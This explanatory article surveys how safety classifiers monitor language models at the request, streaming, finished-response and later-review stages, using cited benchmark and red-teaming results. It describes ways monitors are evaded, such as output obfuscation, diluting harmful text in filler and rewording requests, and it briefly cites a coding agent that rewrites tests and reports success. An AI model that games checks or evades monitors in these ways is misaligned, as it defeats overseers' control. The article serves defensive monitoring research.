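# What a monitor can know at each stage from request to completed response

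## Where a monitor can look and what it can do there

A monitor is any system that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states to detect misuse or misaligned behaviour. Most monitors in use are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Companies run them because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answer them anyway. A monitor can judge the user's request before the model answers, the answer while the model is writing it, the finished answer, or the record of the exchange days later. Judging later gives the monitor more evidence, but by then it can prevent less harm.

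Misuse is harm that the user wants, as when someone asks for working malware. The request usually contains some evidence of this, even if the user has disguised it. Misaligned behaviour is harm that the model causes without being asked. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests and then report success. The request can be entirely innocent in such cases, so any evidence first appears in what the model writes or does.

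### From request to response

The request is everything the model has before it starts to answer: the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's instructions, any attached documents. Many papers call it the prompt. The model then writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text it has written so far (the prefix), draws one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats. With x for the request and y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens, the probability of a whole response is a product, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the starting point for treating a model as a random process:

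P(y_1 … y_T | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_T | x, y_1 … y_(T−1))

Each step is a random draw, so one request has many possible responses. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in twenty, a user who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A single refusal shows only that one possible response was safe, so *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a set length.

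By default, OpenAI's servers generate the entire output before sending any of it, according to the company's developer guide *Streaming API responses*. With streaming, the user can start reading a long response while the model is still writing it, but *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out that parts of the response then reach the user before any monitor has checked them. Exposure is the harmful text that reaches the user in this way before the monitor stops the response.

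### The four stages

| Stage | Text that exists | What the monitor can still prevent | What is already spent or shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The request alone | The whole response | Only the monitor's own running time |
| Prefix | The request and the first t tokens | The rest of the response | The computing for t tokens; with streaming, the user may have read them |
| Finished response | The whole exchange | Delivery, if the system held the response back | The full cost of generation; with streaming, the user has read everything |
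| Later review | The exchange, other exchanges from the same account, sometimes news of what followed | Repetition | Everything, including whatever the user or the model went on to do |

When a classifier sees only the request, acting on its result wastes little computation. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, a refusal before any output returns an empty response with a label for the policy area. Whether Anthropic charges for the refusal depends on how often the classifier is wrong. It charges in three areas where it had measured few false alarms as of September 2026, including biology. It does not charge in cybersecurity, where it warns that benign work can also trigger the classifier.

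While the model is writing, a streaming classifier can repeatedly score the text so far and cut the response off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how the stream then ends with a refusal marker. The customer pays for the request and for the output already streamed. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, which a program can do but a person who has already read it cannot.

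The way to avoid exposure is to hold text back. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the system scans each chunk of the response before passing it on, so every chunk arrives late. In asynchronous mode, the system sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so inappropriate text may stay visible until the scan catches up and blocks later chunks. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in which the system holds back only the tokens before the first check, causing a short delay at the start.

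A monitor that waits for the finished response has the most text to judge, but it is too late to block any of it if the user has been reading along. OpenAI's moderation service scores the request and the response separately, and with streaming it returns the scores only after the full output has been generated. The additional text can also be misleading, since OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

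The final message is often the wrong place to monitor an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mail program. If an agent sends an email halfway through its work, a check on the final message comes too late to stop it. Microsoft lets its customers place checks at four points: the user's input, the action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final output.

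Later review cannot undo anything in the exchange, but it leaves time to use slow, resource-intensive methods and to compare many exchanges. OpenAI lists audit trails, queues for human reviewers and action against accounts among the uses for its scores.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 100 exchanges by how harmful they look, and 4 of them actually are harmful. The harmful ones have the 1st, 2nd, 5th and 20th highest scores. The operator flags the top five.

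Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, here 3/4 = 0.75. Papers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, here 2/96, or about 2%. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch the harmful exchange at place 20, recall rises to 1, but precision drops to 4/20 = 0.20 and the false positive rate rises to 16/96, or about 17%.

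AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones across all possible thresholds. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each harmful case. If the harmful cases rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 20th, the AUPRC is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 4/20) / 4 = 0.70. A perfect ordering scores 1. In a large set of cases, a random ordering scores about the share of harmful cases in the set, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that share. Mishra and colleagues tested the classifier Llama Guard 3 on 6,998 exchanges, of which 3.56% were harmful. It scored 0.885 with the response and 0.052 from the request alone, which is hardly better than chance. However, they had trained it on requests with responses, so withholding the response put it at a disadvantage.

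Rarity also means that most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate sounds low. If harm occurs in 4 exchanges out of 10,000, the monitor above, with the same recall and the same 2% false positive rate, raises 3 correct flags and about 208 wrong ones, for a precision of 1.4%.

### What an ideal monitor would know

Whether an exchange is harmful depends on both the request and the response. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, another begins to list steps, and only the second exchange is harmful. Of the 6,000 requests they put to seven models, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model and 18 drew one from all seven. A response without its request can be equally hard to judge. "Two tablets every four hours" is good or dangerous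 advice depending on which drug the user asked about.

So let J(x, y) be the verdict on request x and finished response y, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After t tokens, an ideal monitor holds the probability

p_t = P(J(x, y) = 1 | x, first t tokens of y)

*ProbGuard* (2026), an early-warning method, defines risk in the same way, as the probability that continuing from the current state of generation produces an unsafe full response. Developers can estimate it by sampling many continuations of a prefix and measuring the fraction that are harmful. The starting value p_0 is the risk given the request alone, and it depends on the model because another model would answer differently. At the last token, p_t becomes 0 or 1 if the verdict depends only on the text. For misaligned behaviour, the verdict often depends on facts outside the exchange, such as whether the tests really passed when the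 model writes "All tests pass", so even an ideal monitor may still be unsure after reading the full response.

The next token will usually move p_t, but not in a direction that the monitor can predict. The present estimate is already the average of the possible next ones, each weighted by the probability that the model writes the token leading to it:

E[p_(t+1) | x, first t tokens] = p_t

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the next sentence could be expected to raise the monitor's estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

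The monitor can expect to become more accurate. Its expected squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the eventual verdict, is p_t(1 − p_t), which is zero at certainty and largest at p_t = 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that, for anyone who updates correctly, the expected fall in this error equals the expected squared movement of the estimate. Squared movement is never negative, so the expected error never rises as text arrives.

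Suppose a request has p_0 = 0.10. The model opens with a refusal with probability 0.7, which lowers p to 0.01, and opens by complying with probability 0.3, which raises p to 0.31. The average is still 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.10. The expected squared error was 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 before the opening and is 0.7 × 0.0099 + 0.3 × 0.2139 = 0.071 after it. The difference, 0.019, equals the expected squared movement in p, 0.7 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.21². If the model opens by complying, however, the expected squared error rises from 0.090 to 0.214, so the monitor's prediction of how the response will end is less certain than it was before the response began.

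The opening of a response is still useful to a monitor. Out of 1,000 such requests, 100 lead to harmful responses. A monitor that reads only the request must either allow all 1,000 responses or block them all, including the 900 harmless ones. A monitor that also reads the opening can stop just the 300 responses that began by complying. This stops 93 of the harmful responses and misses 7, but it also interrupts 207 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a miss.

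An ideal monitor is not bound to raise a false alarm, even if it checks hundreds of prefixes. If its estimate starts at 0.10, it can reach 0.90 at some point in at most 0.10/0.90, or 11%, of responses, because otherwise the average estimate would exceed 0.10. At least nine in ten of the responses that reach 0.90 end in harm. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses a similar martingale argument to bound how often a running estimate ever drops below a safety threshold on a response that would have ended well.

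### Why real classifiers fall short

Real classifiers only approximate p_t, and many are not designed to estimate it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes tools that take a classifier trained on whole responses and run it on prefixes as if each were complete. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a classifier that detects only harm already in the text may pass it, although p_t is high. Training a classifier on prefixes that all carry the final verdict on their response causes the opposite error, because the classifier learns that openings such as "I" or "The" are dangerous whenever they occur in a harmful response. A classifier trained on continuations from models other than the one being monitored estimates a different probability from p_t.

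Augenblick and Rabin prove an equality that can also be used to check a monitor's scores. If the estimates start at 0.10 and end at 0 or 1, their squared movements should add up to 0.09 on average. A larger average means the scores swing more than the evidence warrants. The estimates of geopolitical forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data also moved too much, by about 20%.

More text can make a classifier worse, although an ideal monitor would lose nothing by reading irrelevant text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifier configurations. As total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts correctly passed hardly changed. Recall for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, a classifier built for streaming, fell from 85% to 18% in its strict setting.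 GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B had the smallest drop, from 84% to 69%.

Length explains some of the drop in recall, but dilution of the harmful text explains most of it. When Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful sample, average recall fell from 85% to 68%. With neutral filler, it fell from 76% to 25%. In the six classifiers whose internals they examined, the share of attention (the weight that a model gives to each part of a text) on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five. Removing the filler raised recall from 48% to 70%.

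A model would not normally surround a harmful instruction with encyclopedia articles, so the drop in ordinary use may be smaller. But a streaming classifier that rereads the whole prefix at each check may still give a harmful paragraph less weight late in a long response than it would at the start. Chen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by cutting the text into chunks and scoring each one separately.

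## What the request alone reveals

A request classifier assesses a model's full input before the model starts to answer. Most recent classifiers are language models that developers have fine-tuned to write a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", instead of an answer. The probability that the classifier assigns to the "unsafe" label can serve as its score. If the score passes a threshold, the operator can refuse the request, send it to another model or watch the conversation more closely.

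*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a classifier to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse then wrote requests on each subject. The researchers multiplied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. A pool of ordinary harmless requests kept false alarms down. The classifier also learned to block requests that set up a code for the answer, because a monitor that reads only the answer could not understand the code.

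Harmless requests are hardest to recognise when they share their vocabulary with harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the startup Astroware AI, describes training a classifier on harmless examples that keep the topic and wording of harmful requests but change the intent. The company generated these for every harmful subcategory in its constitution. It splits requests that are too long for the classifier into overlapping windows and flags the whole request if any window looks harmful. This prevents attackers from hiding a harmful question in pages of filler, but reading 10,000 tokens takes about four passes instead of one.

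Blocking a request at this stage keeps the model from writing anything harmful and saves the operator the cost of a response, but only if the model waits for the check to finish. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents starts the check and the agent together to save time, so the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the request fails the check. OpenAI advises developers to make the agent wait if starting it early is too expensive or too risky. The company also checks requests before generating video with Sora 2 and images with ChatGPT Images 2.5. With ChatGPT Images 2.5, it checks the finished image as well.

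### How well classifiers judge requests

Current classifiers mostly agree with human labels on whether a request is harmful. On seven public benchmarks, the HaloGuard models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters reached average F1 scores of 0.909 and 0.921, respectively. The 8-billion-parameter classifier of Kavumba and colleagues averaged 0.882 on the same benchmarks and 0.819 on a different set for responses.

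Some of the remaining errors come from wrong benchmark labels. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with the benchmark and judged the label wrong in 731. One benchmark, for instance, labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The company judged these cases by its own constitution, which favours its product, but it found the label wrong in only 3% of the false alarms. False alarms also depend heavily on language. The smaller model wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests in a group of mostly European languages and 69% in Indian languages.

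*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares grading requests with grading responses on matched data. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 requests covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off, and rated the severity of the request and response separately. GPT-5, used as a grader, had 92% recall and 82% precision on the requests, but 48% recall and 23% precision on the responses. Harmful responses were much rarer than harmful requests, which explains part of the fall in precision but not the fall in recall. Most of the grader's errors on responses involved educational framing or alarming words in harmless text.

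Request classifiers can also stop attacks that get past a model's own safety training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of queries from people Anthropic had paid to break its safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary safety training gave substantial harmful detail in about 14% of cases. Adding a request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding a classifier that checks only the response cut it to 0.5%.

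That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. Anthropic then expanded the harmless part of the constitution and recalibrated the thresholds. The improved system had a false positive rate of about 1.7% on the same kind of traffic and let even fewer of the sampled attacks through, although the attackers had not had a chance to adapt to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request and the response together.

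### Why a correct label does not settle the outcome

Even a perfect label on the request would not determine what the model will write. The figures in Hu and colleagues imply that 854 of their 1,250 requests were harmful, and that 109 of those 854 (12.8%) received a response with any harmful content. So did 32 of the 396 safe requests (8.1%). Learning that a request was harmful would therefore have raised the estimated chance of a harmful response only from 11.3%, the rate across all requests, to 12.8%. The label was more informative about severe harm. All seven of the most severe responses followed harmful requests, while 29 of the 32 harmful responses to safe requests were at the lowest harmful level. The gap between harmful and safe requests is probably wider in ordinary traffic, where most safe requests are far from these four subjects.

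Part of the uncertainty comes from the randomness in how a model picks its tokens. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using four temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is) and five random seeds. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew more than one type of answer. At temperature 1, where only the seed changed, 13% to 24% still did.

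These flips were by far most common in requests for copyrighted text, while answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Requests with blatant words such as "bomb" also drew slightly more consistent answers. The ideal monitor's p_0, the risk given the request alone, is close to 0 for many blatant requests to a well-trained model. For a borderline request, p_0 can be far from both 0 and 1, and no classifier that sees only the request can do better than report that probability.

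Ambiguous requests are also difficult because small changes in wording can decide how a model treats them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe asking OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture in two ways. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to". Such requests are called dual-use because they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

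*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this across 20 models, using 115 dual-use requests in five wordings each. On average, all five wordings drew safe responses for 53% of requests, and all five drew unsafe responses for 21%. For the remaining 25%, some wordings drew safe responses and others did not. Many models ran at their default temperature and answered each wording only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance rather than wording.

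After a model had answered a dual-use request unsafely, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the request again, without its answer, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. In these cases the model could assess the request correctly and still write a harmful response. A request classifier that made the same assessment would have been right to flag the request, but a monitor could not tell from that assessment alone whether the model would respond safely.

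Safety training can also make the request a poorer guide to whether the response will be harmful. OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues instead set the reward to the response's safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score. A model gets no reward for a clearly unsafe answer, however helpful, and little for an unhelpful refusal. It therefore learns to answer a dual-use request with general information and leave out the dangerous detail. GPT-5's share of safe responses to dual-use requests was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. A classifier that blocked those requests would therefore block more harmless answers than before.

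### Seven models, the same requests

Mishra and colleagues measured how far labels on requests diverge from what models write. They collected 6,000 requests from four public datasets, which had labelled 53% of them malicious, and gave each to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. After they dropped 56 cases without a clear verdict, 41,944 pairs of request and response remained.

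To check the judge, two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with one of them on 95% of pairs and with the other on 93%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. But the two people differed in strictness. One marked 161 responses as harmful, the other marked 103, and the judge marked 163.

Across the full corpus, the request and response labels agreed for 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. Agreement could not have exceeded about 51%, because 53% of requests were labelled malicious and only 3.66% of responses were harmful. The request labels were still informative, as the published counts imply that roughly 1,500 of the 1,535 harmful responses followed requests labelled malicious. Blocking every request labelled malicious would have prevented nearly all the harmful responses, but also more than 20,000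 harmless ones.

The label "malicious" has different meanings across the datasets, which inflates the number of harmless responses. In AdvBench it marks a harmful instruction, while in two other datasets it marks a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. By Mishra and colleagues' counts, 84% of the malicious labels mark prompt injections. An injection need not ask for anything harmful, so a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests might block far fewer harmless responses than a monitor that blocked every request labelled malicious.

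The outcome also depended on the model. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The larger Llama and Qwen models were safer than the smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model was the least safe of its family. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the requests (8.5%). Of these 509, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, 43 from all three Gemma models and no others, and only 18 (3.5%) from all seven models.

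These counts limit what any request classifier could achieve without knowing which model will answer. On average, about three of the seven models gave a harmful response to each of the 509 requests, for a total of 1,535. A classifier that blocked exactly those requests for every model would stop all the harmful responses, but also about 2,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 43%. An operator who runs a single model can do better by training the classifier on that model's responses.

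Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on requests paired with their responses, then tested them with and without the responses. The test set had 6,998 pairs, about 249 of them harmful. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report, with a separate threshold for each type of input.

| Classifier | AUPRC, request only | AUPRC, with response | Harmful caught and false alarms, request only | Harmful caught and false alarms, with response |
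|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 212 and about 2,800 | 218 and 73 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 153 and 167 | 178 and 117 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 147 and 153 | 189 and 139 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 152 and 175 | 188 and 104 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 166 and 196 | 187 and 118 |

LAYA, a small model built for making decisions, ranked cases best from the request alone. It caught about 153 of the 249 harmful request-response pairs but raised 167 false alarms, so more than half of its flags were wrong. When it also saw the response, it caught 25 more harmful pairs and raised 50 fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 did best overall when it saw the response, catching 218 harmful pairs with 73 false alarms. Without the response, it had to flag more than 40% of all pairs to catch about as many. Most of the benefit of seeing the response came from the first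 third of it.

The request alone still helped predict the outcome. Random ordering would give an AUPRC of about 0.04. On requests, the other four classifiers scored 0.04 to 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.38 to 0.51 afterwards. After fine-tuning on actual outcomes, they could partly predict which requests these models tend to comply with, not just which ones sound malicious.

The comparison probably overstates the gap between the two inputs, because Mishra and colleagues did not train a classifier on requests alone. The seven models are also small by current standards, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may comply with different requests. Each model answered each request only once, and a second run would probably change some of the labels, given the instability Larsen found.

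### When to block on the request alone

Although Mishra and colleagues argue for monitoring the response, they suggest that operators could keep blocking requests in the most severe categories. A monitor that waits for the response lets the model write some harmful text before intervening, and it will miss some cases. For most subjects, an operator can accept these failures in return for fewer wrongful refusals, but even one miss may be too many when the request is for help with a weapon capable of mass casualties.

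A rough calculation shows how much severity matters. Let C be how many times worse a harmful response is than a wrongful refusal, and let m be the share of harmful responses that later monitors miss. Leaving aside exposure before a later monitor stops the response, blocking a request does more good than harm if

p_0 × m × C > 1 − p_0

Suppose later monitors miss one harmful response in ten. If a harmful response is 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, blocking the request is justified only when the model is more likely than not to respond harmfully. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. Request classifiers are imprecise, but when the harm is that severe, an operator can tolerate dozens of wrongful refusals for each harmful response prevented.

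Blocking based on the request alone is easiest to justify when the request has no legitimate answer. OpenAI's classifiers for Sora 2 cover one such case, sexual content involving minors, where blocking hardly affects honest users. Blocking is much harder to justify in biology. Yuan and colleagues report that most high-risk biology requests are dual-use, so a rule that blocked them all would also turn away students and researchers. They describe the older approach as a choice between refusing every virology question and risking the release of dangerous information.

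A request can also contain decisive evidence that the response lacks. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", OpenAI's policy is for the model to decline, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. If the model answered anyway, a monitor that read only the answer might see nothing wrong with it. But users who expect a monitor are unlikely to state their purpose so openly. In Anthropic's test, one of the two main tactics in the most successful attacks was to reword a question about a toxin as an innocent-sounding one about extracting protein, which removes much of the evidence a request classifier relies on.

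## Judging a response with and without its request

A user can hide a harmful purpose behind an innocent-sounding request, but the model must still write something that serves that purpose. The response shows whether the model complied, how much detail it gave and which of its many possible answers it produced.

Seeing the response as well as the request helps a classifier only if it can judge responses. Mishra and colleagues tested their five classifiers as released, before fine-tuning them. Adding the response raised WildGuard's AUPRC from 0.041 to 0.615 and Llama Guard 3's from 0.037 to 0.252. The other three gained little because their developers had not built them to read responses. All five classifiers always had the request too, so these results do not measure how well they would judge a response alone, as an output-only classifier has to.

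### When the request holds the key

Someone is planning a surprise party for a flatmate who often looks over their shoulder. They ask a model for a schedule and tell it to call the cake "the printer" and the guests "the files". The model answers, "Collect the printer at four and keep the files in the garage until six." A classifier trained to detect party plans would find only office errands in the response alone, but anyone who has read the request would know what the response means.

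No amount of training would let a classifier work this out from the response alone. With J(x, y) again as the verdict on request x and response y, the best score an output-only classifier can give is the average verdict over all the requests that might have led to the response:

P(J = 1 | y) = Σ P(x | y) × J(x, y), summed over all requests x

Suppose a model gives this answer in 1,000 exchanges, 998 about a printer and some files and 2 about a party. The best score a classifier can give from the response alone is then 0.002 for every exchange. An operator who stopped every response with that score would interrupt 499 harmless ones for each party plan. An ideal classifier that also read the requests would score the printer exchanges 0 and the party exchanges 1.

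Attackers exploit this gap by getting the model to disguise a harmful answer as a harmless one, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls output obfuscation. Some disguises don't depend on the request. For example, a classifier can learn to read answers in a common encoding without seeing what the user asked.

Disguise also tends to make answers worse. Anthropic's researchers tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The wide gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

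### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented a system that paired their request classifier with an output-only classifier. They trained both on synthetic data generated from their constitution. To make the output-only classifier's training data, they used a language model without safety training to write harmful and harmless answers, and another model to filter out accidental refusals. They relied on the request classifier to block codes that the output-only classifier could not read.

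The output-only classifier was a streaming classifier: after each token, it estimated the probability that the full response would be harmful. A stop is final, because the classifier never gets to read the reassuring text that might have followed. The researchers therefore wanted to train the classifier on its highest score so far, not just its current one. But then only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal, which can make training unstable. They solved this by moving gradually from one to the other. With s_t for the score after token t, the training used

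(1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

where ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Anthropic tested an improved version of the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement, 86% of them succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

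Sharma and colleagues had kept only prompts that drew harmful answers from a model without safety training, so the 86% doesn't show that most jailbreak attempts worked on Claude at the time. The 4.4% was measured on complete responses, although in a separate check the system cut responses off too late in only about 1% of attempts.

Anthropic also paid people to attack its systems, a practice known as red-teaming. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants failed to find one for the early prototype, which was too strict for ordinary use.

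In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. For five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions. Over the next two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Disguising the model's output was among the most successful tactics. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful.

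### The exchange classifier

In January 2026, Anthropic published a replacement for its older system, which evaluated requests and responses separately. The new system is a single exchange classifier that judges the response together with its request. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the old system's weakness to the separate evaluation, because attackers had found hidden ways to link requests and responses.

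The exchange classifier first scores the request on its own. If the request passes, the model starts to answer, and the classifier reads the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them. Each new score accounts for the request and everything the model has written so far. The system stores its computations for earlier text, so it does not reprocess the whole exchange for every batch. In the party example, the classifier would still have the agreed meanings of "printer" and "files" in its context when the schedule appeared.

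Anthropic's researchers found that their request classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on exchanges, so they used it unchanged. It had already learned to recognise coded communication, and questions that attackers had hidden in a request often became easier to detect once the model began to answer them.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic again offered rewards for attacks. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

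| | Request classifier and output-only classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that reads the response | A smaller internal model | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
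| Average reported time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing cost of the classifiers, older system = 100 | 100 | 150 |

Attackers found a little under half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the older classifiers. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older ones, but this increase was much less than 50% of the computing used by the guarded model. The improvement did not come from refusing more often, since Anthropic had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and the exchange classifier refused a smaller share of production traffic in its first week.

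### How much of the improvement came from the request

Fifteen vulnerabilities are too few for a firm conclusion. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally robust, we would expect it to have 3 or 4 of the 15. It would have two or fewer by chance about 25% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its vulnerability rate to the older system's is about 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could be much better than the older system, or worse. Even this range may be too narrow, because it treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and one successful attacker may have found several. On the other hand, a later cascade of exchange classifiers had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate, although Anthropic had replaced half of the questions by then.

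Classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. Anthropic gave the classifier that read the responses the request as context, but also made it larger. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement may have come from size. An operator could also use the extra computing for a larger output-only classifier, but Anthropic did not report testing one.

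The two systems also guarded different models. Opus 4 is more capable than Sonnet 3.7, so it might be better at following an attacker's convoluted instructions, or it might refuse more of them on its own. Anthropic's researchers expected the difference to matter little because their earlier work had shown that a guarded system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

Reporting vulnerabilities per query corrects for the unequal effort only if every query is equally likely to expose a weakness. Attackers learn as they go, and those who faced the older system had three times as many queries to build on early successes. Anthropic also counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. That filter depends on the classifier under attack, so the two totals may not measure effort in the same way.

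A cleaner experiment gives one classifier the same responses with and without their requests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama Guard 3 8B on a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. When the request and the response were both harmful, the classifier flagged the request but passed the response in 16% of cases when it judged the response with the request, and in 26% when it judged the response alone. When the request was harmful but the response was safe, it flagged the request but also wrongly flagged the response in 4% of cases with the request and 1% without.

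Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the classifier partly takes a shortcut, treating a response as harmful because the request was. Whether the shortcut helps depends on how often harmful requests get harmful responses. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, at most 7% of responses to requests labelled malicious were harmful. At that rate, the classifier would catch about 7 more harmful responses and raise about 28 more false alarms per 1,000 malicious requests if it could read the request.

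An operator could make a similar trade by lowering the threshold of an output-only classifier, so the experiment does not establish that reading the request made Llama Guard better at telling harmful responses from safe ones. The request should matter most when the answer is disguised, but the harm in this benchmark is usually evident from the response itself. Anthropic's red-teaming did include disguised answers, although it had confounds.

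### When more context misleads

The request can also contain material that distracts a classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents and attach them to the user's question before the model answers. Five classifiers judged about 54,000 responses to harmful questions twice, once with the question alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached.

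The passages changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average, and in about 15% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that the classifier had been right without the passages in 64% of them. If that sample is representative, the passages turned about five verdicts in 100 from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

Adding a single passage caused most of the changes in verdicts. For four of the five classifiers, random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones, possibly because related text is harder to ignore. She et al. also tried telling the classifiers how to treat the added context and letting the GPT-OSS models reason for longer, but neither helped much.

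Requests are often long. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average response was 607. An exchange classifier may therefore have to find a few harmful sentences after many pages of harmless material. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers often miss harmful text in these conditions. An output-only classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't read the request.

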